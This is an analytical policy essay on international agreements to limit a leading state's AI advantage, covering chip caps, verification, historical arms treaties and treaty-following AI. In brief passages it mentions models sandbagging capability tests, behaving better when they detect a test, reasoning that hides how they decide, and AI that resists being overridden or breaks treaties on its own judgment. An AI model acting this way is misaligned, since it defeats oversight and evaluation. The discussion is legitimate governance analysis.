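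## Widening the promise from no attack to limits on relative advantage

A leader that has promised only not to attack can still withhold chips, spread propaganda or build a missile shield. Its rivals might therefore ask it to promise more. The table lists eight further terms, roughly from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Term | Route it would close | What the leader could still do |
|---|---|---|
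| No interference in another state's politics | Persuasion | Outgrow and out-research everyone |
| No cutting off of essential supplies | Most use of chokepoints | Refuse to sell anything new |
| Guaranteed access to frontier AI | AI as a chokepoint, and part of the research route | Keep its chips, factories and profits |
| Shared benefits or ownership stakes | None, though others would gain from the leader's growth | Control its own technology |
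| Agreed division of space resources | The last stage of growth, when a temporary lead becomes permanent | Dominate the economy on Earth |
| Limits on strategic defences | Using wealth or research to cancel a nuclear deterrent | Grow without limit |
| Caps on computing power or its distribution | Much of growth and research | Make better use of its share |
| A halt to superintelligence for all | An intelligence explosion | Keep its present lead and grow with existing AI |

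A ban on political interference would mostly repeat existing law, but it could specify what AI systems may not do. A ban on cutting off supplies would rule out embargoes like the one that helped push Japan to war in 1941. It would also rule out most sanctions, so governments would probably insist on exceptions.

States could divide space resources most easily now, while nobody earns much from them, but they would need a formula. The United States has about 25% of the world's output and 4% of its people, so dividing by output would give it about six times as much as dividing by population. The Law of the Sea Convention offers a partial model. A company that wants to mine the deep seabed must identify an area large enough for two mines, and an international authority can reserve one of the two sites for developing countries. The United States never joined the convention, partly because it objected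 to the seabed rules.

### Access to AI and a share of the proceeds

Other countries want guaranteed access because American policy changed several times in 2026. The government lifted its June controls on Anthropic's newest models within weeks, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again. The Trump administration also asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

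A guarantee would have to specify how soon access comes. The European Union got access to Anthropic's Mythos model about two months after the first American organisations did, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. Such a delay matters little at today's pace of research, but if AI made research ten times faster, two months would bring as much progress as 20 months do now.

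Countries that don't trust such a guarantee could build their own models. In an interview with Tom Reed, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment puts the cost for a group of allied democracies at around $500 billion over four years.

The leader could instead share money or technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the research group GovAI, gives three reasons to do so: to help poorer countries grow, to let them develop AI on their own terms, and to serve geopolitical aims such as winning cooperation on AI governance. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, in Tech Policy Press, warns that the United States could use sharing to reinforce its dominance, since recipients would depend on the giver.

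Shares in the leader's AI companies would give other countries an income that grew with the leader's lead. But the leader's government could freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

### Davidson's plan for middle powers

Davidson's 2026 plan for middle powers combines several of these terms and is the fullest proposal of its kind. Its first part is the bargain of chips for AI access. Davidson fears that superintelligence could leave the United States producing 99% of the world's output.

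The plan begins with keeping as much economic and military leverage as possible while AI is improving fastest. Davidson thinks access to frontier AI might be enough to keep the middle powers economically important indefinitely, because most of the factories, workers and know-how that AI needs are outside the United States. This argument is weaker if one AI company has a monopoly and can keep most of the profit, or if the United States can use robots to build new factories quickly at home.

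He also advises middle powers to build factories, robots and batteries, and those with nuclear weapons to keep their ability to retaliate. Unlike Leicht, he doesn't recommend that middle powers build frontier models, because he thinks they would struggle to catch up.

If the United States heads for total dominance anyway, the middle powers would ask for a pause in AI development. Davidson expects the United States to refuse if it thinks the risk of losing control of AI is low, and a pause would only postpone the problem. So the middle powers would also ask it to build superintelligence that refuses to help crush other states. At a minimum, the AI would never help to attack those states or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could also promise to keep sharing frontier AI and other new technology.

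The minimum promise would leave other countries free and probably rich, but possibly very far behind. Suppose world output grew a thousandfold while the share produced outside the United States fell from 75% to 1%. The other countries would be about 13 times as rich as today, and the United States about 4,000 times. If world output grew only fiftyfold, the same fall in share would leave the other countries a third poorer than they are now. Equal access to AI is meant to preserve their relative standing as well, which matters for anything growth can't increase, such as influence over international rules.

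Davidson argues that the minimum promise would require the United States to give up little, since it could still become as rich as it liked and has little wish to rule other nations. In return, the others would trade with it and leave its data centres alone. He accepts that truly binding the United States might mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, and suggests a milder, two-year promise as an alternative.

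The countries the plan would reassure are mostly American allies, which are very unlikely to attack the United States. China is more likely to attack, but the plan has the middle powers help the United States beat China. To reduce the risk of war, the United States would have to extend the refusal clause to China too.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

States have limited their relative strength before. The 1922 naval treaty, published in Britain as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a limit of 35,000 tons per ship, the three largest navies would eventually have had 15, 15 and 9 capital ships. The United States gave up 13 unfinished ships, though it could turn two of them into aircraft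 carriers.

Japan's navy wanted 70% of American strength and got 60%. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a freeze on fortifying Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan.

Governments scrapped ships as promised and cut their naval budgets. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, which were smaller, and the navies began to compete in those. A 1927 conference to limit cruisers failed. A second treaty, in 1930, gave Japan just under 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but less in the heavy cruisers its admirals cared about most. The Japanese prime minister who had pushed the treaty through was shot and later died.

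In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty required. Its ambassador called for "the discontinuance of the ratio system" in his note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries should have equal security but not equal armaments, because their defensive needs differ. Davidson's minimum promise also offers security without equality, and Japan's rejection of the ratio system suggests that a proud rival might not accept it for long.

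Japan did badly by leaving the treaty. Its planners expected to have 30% of American strength by 1944, half of what the treaty ratio had allowed.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) set equal limits for the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, so neither side could switch to an uncapped type as the navies had switched to cruisers. According to FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, each side's retaliatory missiles could still get through.

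The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States, the stronger party, withdrew. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints President George W. Bush's announcement of December 2001, in which he said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue states". In its formal notice to Russia, the United States noted that it had made the treaty with the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. By then the United States had much less to fear from Russia, and so less reason to accept a limit.

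Ships and interceptors were much easier to cap than economic growth would be. A battleship took years to build, was hard to hide and was useful only for war. Finance ministers also welcomed naval limits because navies were expensive. Growth comes from millions of private decisions and has no units that a government could scrap. Capping it would also leave a state's own citizens poorer than they would otherwise be.

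Computing power is the nearest equivalent to tonnage, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are easy to see. But the same chip can help design a medicine or a weapon. Chips also go out of date quickly, whereas capital ships under the naval treaty were expected to serve for 20 years.

### What a 60% cap would cost the leader

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power, of which the leader has 60, and the total grows to 1,000. If a treaty holds the leader's share at 60%, the leader will have 600 units, ten times as many as before. How much the leader gives up depends on how far its share would otherwise have risen. The delays in the table are based on computing power doubling every six months, as in the model of agreements to pause AI in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026).

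| Leader's share without a cap | Units without a cap | Units given up | Delay to the leader | Its lead over everyone else combined, without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 0 | None | 1.5 times |
| 75% | 750 | 150 (20%) | 1.9 months | 3 times |
| 90% | 900 | 300 (33%) | 3.5 months | 9 times |
| 99% | 990 | 390 (39%) | 4.3 months | 99 times |

The leader never loses more than 40% of its computing power, or about four months of growth, but it can lose almost all of its relative advantage because its lead stays at 1.5 times.

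The table assumes that somebody else gets the chips the leader gives up. Suppose the leader would otherwise have 900 of the world's 1,000 units, leaving 100 for everyone else. Without a transfer, the cap would limit the leader to 150 units, and the world would have only 250. The leader would do better to sell 300 units to the others and keep 600. A follower could also hold the leader back by refusing to buy or build chips, so the treaty might have to count toward the follower's total any chips it had turned down at a fair price.

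A 60% cap covering only the United States and China would bind the United States immediately. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that America has 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China. To get down to 60% of the combined total, America would have to hand over about a third of its chips to China or stop adding more until China's supply had grown six- to eightfold. If China's supply doubled every six months, that growth would take about a year and a half.

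*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests capping total data-centre computing, or giving each bloc of states the power to switch off much of the others' AI hardware. It accepts that the balance of power could still shift in other ways even if general-purpose AI were fully equal. States under a cap would compete harder on software, which the cap doesn't cover.

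### A halt for everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt mainly because superintelligence might escape human control, but it says that a halt would also reduce geopolitical instability. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from a website that accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, shows what the terms might be:

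- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times that.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared and monitored facility.
- States that don't join may not own or run such hardware.

A halt would stop the leader from using superintelligence to dominate, but it wouldn't make the rivals equal. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, in which the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040, with AI at the level of top human experts. AI that good could transform an economy without improving further, and five years is long enough for a fast-growing leader to pull far ahead.

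The parties would also have to decide when a halt ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for resuming development. Any party could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

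### Arguments for and against widening

The main reason to widen the promise is to weaken a rival's motive to strike. Limits can do this without stopping the rival's decline if they slow it enough, because a slow decline is less likely than a sudden one to make fighting worthwhile.

Limits that bring the two sides closer together could also make cheating more dangerous. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, which leaves the leader much less time to respond to a secret project.

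A share cap makes the leader give up the most when its lead would otherwise be largest, which is also when its rivals are least able to make it agree. But the danger of war may also be greatest then. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* sets out the case for American restraint, in which a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to threaten America's security. A country that accepted this could give up a huge lead with little regret. By the same reasoning, a rival with secure nuclear weapons has less need to ask for limits.

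Some limits would delay AI's benefits for everyone, a halt most of all, while access guarantees would probably spread them faster. Whether a halt is worth the delay depends mainly on how dangerous superintelligence is. Gan's illustrative scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which would make a five-year delay seem a small loss by comparison. If instead the chance of everyone dying is 1%, and a five-year halt would remove it, the halt would save about 80 million lives in expectation. It would still lead to more deaths than it prevented if faster AI could have prevented more than about 16 million deaths a year, roughly a quarter of all deaths.

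Widening the promise may also protect repressive governments. A ban on political interference would help them control what their citizens hear, and access to frontier AI would help them watch those citizens. The parties could exclude police and surveillance uses, but they would struggle to enforce this inside another country. A plain promise not to attack already protects such governments from invasion, so the main harm from widening it would be the loss of peaceful pressure on them. Another reply, from Davidson, is that the leading country's own political system might fail, which would affect everyone if that country dominated the world.

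### Who would sign, and when

States are most likely to accept limits before they know who will be ahead. Suppose the winner would get 90% of the world's wealth and the loser 10% without a cap, but 60% and 40% with one. A government that cares only about its average share will refuse the cap once it thinks it is more likely than not to win. One that values every doubling of its wealth equally will accept the cap unless it is more than about 77% sure of winning. Cautious governments might therefore agree early on, but the leader would lose interest as it became more sure of winning.

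The followers' bargaining power also shrinks as the gap grows. Davidson therefore wants middle powers to start now, for instance by demanding to see the model specifications of powerful AI that the American government uses. A paper introduced by eva b on the forum LessWrong warns against the "Vassal's Wager", in which a weaker state allies with a superpower and hopes the winner will respect its sovereignty. The paper proposes that middle powers make a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers.

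China has more leverage, but much of it is military. In a scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company automates almost all remote work while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the United States agrees to slow down and let China verify the slowdown. China might also get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

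A no-attack commitment would forbid the threat that produces this deal. A follower that signed one before securing limits would give up its strongest means of getting them, so it would do better to negotiate both together. Such a joint negotiation seems unlikely in the current talks between the United States and China. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends confining the talks to shared technical dangers and leaving out export controls and access to American models.

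## Whether limits on advantage can be checked and kept

An advantage builds up over years through lawful acts such as opening a factory or training a better model. No single act makes it too large, so a rival has no one event to notice, as it would with a missile strike. A state that promises to limit its advantage therefore has to let its rival measure something. The table shows what an inspector could measure for each term that states might add to a no-attack commitment.

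| Term | What an inspector would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No interference in politics | What AI systems tell the other country's people and officials | Proving that a government ordered the slant |
| No cutting off of supplies | Deliveries and working services | Telling a cut-off from a genuine shortage |
| Guaranteed access to AI | Which models foreign customers can use | The leader may keep better models to itself |
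| Shared benefits | Payments received | Companies can shift or hide profits |
| Division of space resources | Objects in orbit and on other bodies | Agreeing how much each one is worth |
| Limits on strategic defences | Interceptors, launchers and radars | Telling an interceptor from an ordinary satellite |
| Caps on computing power | How many chips each side has | Hidden sites and better software |
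| A halt to superintelligence | What every large group of chips is doing | Hidden sites, and research that needs few chips |

Inspecting economic growth itself would be impractical, because trade figures and electricity use would show that a country was growing too fast but not which company or official had broken a rule.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* divides the promises states could make about AI into two kinds. "Balance of power guarantees" stop any state from getting too far ahead. "Sovereignty guarantees" let a state get ahead but stop it from threatening others, as a no-attack commitment does. Leading states would much prefer to give sovereignty guarantees, while states that are behind have reason to demand balance of power guarantees before they lose their bargaining power.

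### Counting chips

Computing power is the easiest part of an AI lead to count. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find that inspectors could watch declared data centres and cut their power if necessary. Inspectors could also track newly made chips, since only a handful of firms make the most advanced ones. Finding existing chips in undeclared places is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

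Satellites can usually spot a data centre with at least 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above that power level and missed all four below it. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is trying to conceal them, though intelligence agencies may find more than public researchers can.

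A cap on the leader's share of computing power is much easier to check than a halt, because hidden chips would matter less. Under a halt, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would be a serious breach. At typical efficiency, it could reach the draft halt treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about three days and match the training of GPT-4 in about two months. Under a treaty that capped the leader's share at 60%, the same site would hardly matter. Even if the leader secretly owned all of the million missing chips, its true share would be only about 62%.

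Counting chips doesn't show how well a state uses them. Suppose two states have equal numbers of chips, but the leader's software becomes three times as efficient each year and its rival's only twice as efficient. After three years the leader gets 3.4 times as much out of its chips as its rival, without having broken a cap on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research itself, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some of these methods aren't ready to use. States could instead cap AI systems' capabilities, as measured by tests, but they would need tests that a developer couldn't cheat by training its system to underperform.

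### Secrets and cheating

Checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive than counting them. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military AI look almost the same and AI is used throughout a state's economy and armed forces. To tell the two kinds apart, inspectors might have to see algorithms and training data, which would expose commercial and military secrets. A nuclear inspector's visit to a power station, by contrast, reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

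Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable as distinct from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware. They point out that missiles and space rockets were hard to tell apart until the superpowers put their missiles in underground silos and kept launching space rockets from above ground. Recognisable military AI would make a no-attack commitment easier to check, but it would do little to help check a limit on economic advantage, which would come mostly from civilian AI.

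Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an AI agreement intending to cheat, and that American courts would enforce the agreement at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it. They add that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools instead.

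One of their examples is Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles. The other parties knew about the violations and did nothing, so better inspection would not have helped. The record of detecting violations by the Soviet Union, their other example, is mixed. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the breach six years later. But after joining the 1972 ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme, partly in laboratories that passed for civilian ones. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Like the radar, a large data centre would be easier to detect than AI research, which more closely resembles the work in those laboratories.

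Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has a similar weakness. Export controls and a cap on computing power both rely on keeping track of the chips made in a few factories, and smugglers can defeat either.

The American and Chinese governments are still far from negotiating inspections. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the incident channel they discussed in September is only an alert system. Neither side has explained how the November agreement on human control of military AI will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even with full access, an inspector would struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or approved what the AI recommended without weighing it. Researchers from both countries are studying verification together, and *US-China Verification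 of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what might be possible.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Special hardware might let states prove things about their AI without revealing their secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing a second processor in a case with each AI chip to monitor what goes in and out of the chip. This design could help a state show that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability. It could also let a leading developer install its model on another state's chips so that the state could use the model privately and permanently but not copy or alter it. That would make a guarantee of access much harder to withdraw.

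Such chips could also enforce rules that no state can change alone, by accepting new rules only if all or most of the parties have signed them. But a state that secretly found a flaw in the chips might be the only one able to evade the rules, and it could refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least ready. Cloud companies' records are available now, but chips that reliably count their own calculations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread. A programme that began today would therefore finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. The chips wouldn't have to be unbreakable. A government with a specialist laboratory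 could probably defeat the protection on a few, but tampering with thousands would be impractical and likely to leave evidence.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of individual chips, which would avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. The monitoring would produce raw evidence of how the data centre was used, which inspectors would still have to check against the rules.

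### Why aggressive leaders can look restrained

Even a promise that inspectors can check gives little assurance if the leader can later break it without serious harm to itself. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of loss that a leader could accept to make its promise believable. Suppose the leader would lose 20 units by going to war now. An aggressive leader would gain 100 units by waiting and then exploiting its advantage, while a restrained leader would gain nothing by exploiting it.

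| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | What an aggressive leader would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow its specification | Pay up to 120, then exploit its advantage |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Yearly funding for foreign inspectors | The same |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation | Promise, then break the promise if the damage is below 100 |
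| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Assets in escrow | Pay, then break the promise if the deposit is below 100 |

A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of at most 20 to avoid the war, because beyond that it would be better off fighting. An aggressive leader would accept up to 120, because it would both avoid the war and gain the prize. The rival therefore learns nothing when the leader accepts such a cost. The last two kinds of cost can work without revealing the leader's intentions, because a large enough penalty makes even an aggressive leader prefer to keep its word.

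The main obstacle is that the leader may outgrow the penalty, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem". A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3% of American output now, but only 0.1% or so if the economy grew 25-fold. They suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in another country as the deposit. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This deposit could grow with the AI industry, and the United States wouldn't need it back. A dominant United States might be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.

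The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. An American president who sincerely promises restraint today will be out of office by early 2029. Giving Congress more control over first strikes would help a little, but lawmakers would have to write the rules carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by AI weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

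The leader can reassure a rival more easily when the rival is unsure whether the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival will fight if it puts the chance of being trampled above 10%. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and sees a 50% chance that the United States would use it to trample others, the United States has to bring that 50% down to 10%. Now suppose the rival sees only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so. The overall chance of being trampled is then 12.5%, and the United States only has to lower the rival's estimate that it would trample others from 50% to 40%.

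Patell and Guest also point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. But uncertainty about which country will lead could disappear quickly if AI began to improve itself and one country visibly pulled ahead. Rivals would then become more frightened and find promises less convincing.

### Removing the option to attack

A leader could instead try to make itself unable to trample anyone, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". It could build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or that refuse to use them. Developers can't yet do either reliably, and users often find ways around refusals. The rival would still have to rule out hidden systems. Because ordinary research can lead to new weapons, a strict guarantee might also have to forbid much useful science.

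The guarantee would also have to survive each new generation of AI. A system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same restriction, but if each generation had a 95% chance of passing the restriction on, the restriction would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. A guarantee that did survive would create another danger, because it would deliberately prevent developers from changing one of the system's goals, and they want to be able to correct goals that turn out to be wrong.

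A weaker option, available now, is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications. A leader could change the text later, but a public process for changing it would give rivals some warning.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their government except where an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for relevant clauses, consider what they mean and refuse if a breach seemed too likely. If this worked, states would need fewer intrusive inspections. AI is already fairly good at legal argument. In 2025, AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition earned average to superior scores. But models sometimes behave better when they detect a test, and their written reasoning doesn't always show how they reached an answer. A rival would also need proof that the agents in use were the ones it had approved.

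Treaty-following AI suits a no-attack commitment much better than a limit on advantage. An agent can recognise that an order to wreck a power station would break the commitment, but an agent designing a better battery can't tell whether its work will push its country over a limit. The limit applies to the combined effect of millions of such tasks.

Davidson raises a more basic objection, which is that enforcing promises with AI could mean permanently handing it power. A promise enforced by AI would bind the United States only if the country couldn't escape it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, changing the law or sending the army to destroy the AI's data centres. To confirm this, other states would have to judge whether the AI could defeat every attempt to override it, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. Inspecting how developers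 trained the system wouldn't be enough.

His two-year version of the promise might cover a period when better software improved AI very quickly. After that, the United States would depend more on its allies' chips and chipmaking machines. A time limit makes the promise much less dangerous for the country that gives it, but other states would still have to judge whether the AI could resist being overridden for two years. A fixed end date might also give a rival such as China, which doesn't control those supplies, a reason to attack shortly before the promise expired.

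### Which promise is easier to check and keep

A no-attack commitment is easier to check than a cap on computing power, but the evidence of a breach usually comes too late.

| | No-attack commitment | Cap on each side's share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a breach | A strike or a destructive cyber operation | Owning too many chips |
| Who would notice | The victim, though it may not know who did it | Inspectors, satellites and spies |
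| When they would notice | Usually after the damage | Possibly while the data centre is under construction |
| Effect of a small breach | Could be severe | Slight |
| What the promise leaves unchecked | New weapons and dormant malware | Better software |

AI agents could make attacks harder to interpret. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that an agent that is loyal to its government but ignores the law might break a treaty because it expects its government to benefit. The victim couldn't easily tell whether anyone had ordered the attack, and might assume someone had.

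A cap on advantage takes more work to check than a no-attack commitment, but it gives the leader more reason to keep its other promises. If the leader never gets far ahead, the penalties for breaking its word still matter to it, and its rival can still defend itself. Under a no-attack commitment alone, the leader may grow so strong that it no longer fears any penalty, and its rival must then rely on its goodwill.

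The leading country has little reason to accept a cap while its rival might cheat, and a reliable way to check what chips are being used for is probably at least five years away. Until then, a cap would have to rest on counting chips and large data centres. The count would be accurate enough to show which country had most of the world's computing power, but it wouldn't show what either country was doing with it.
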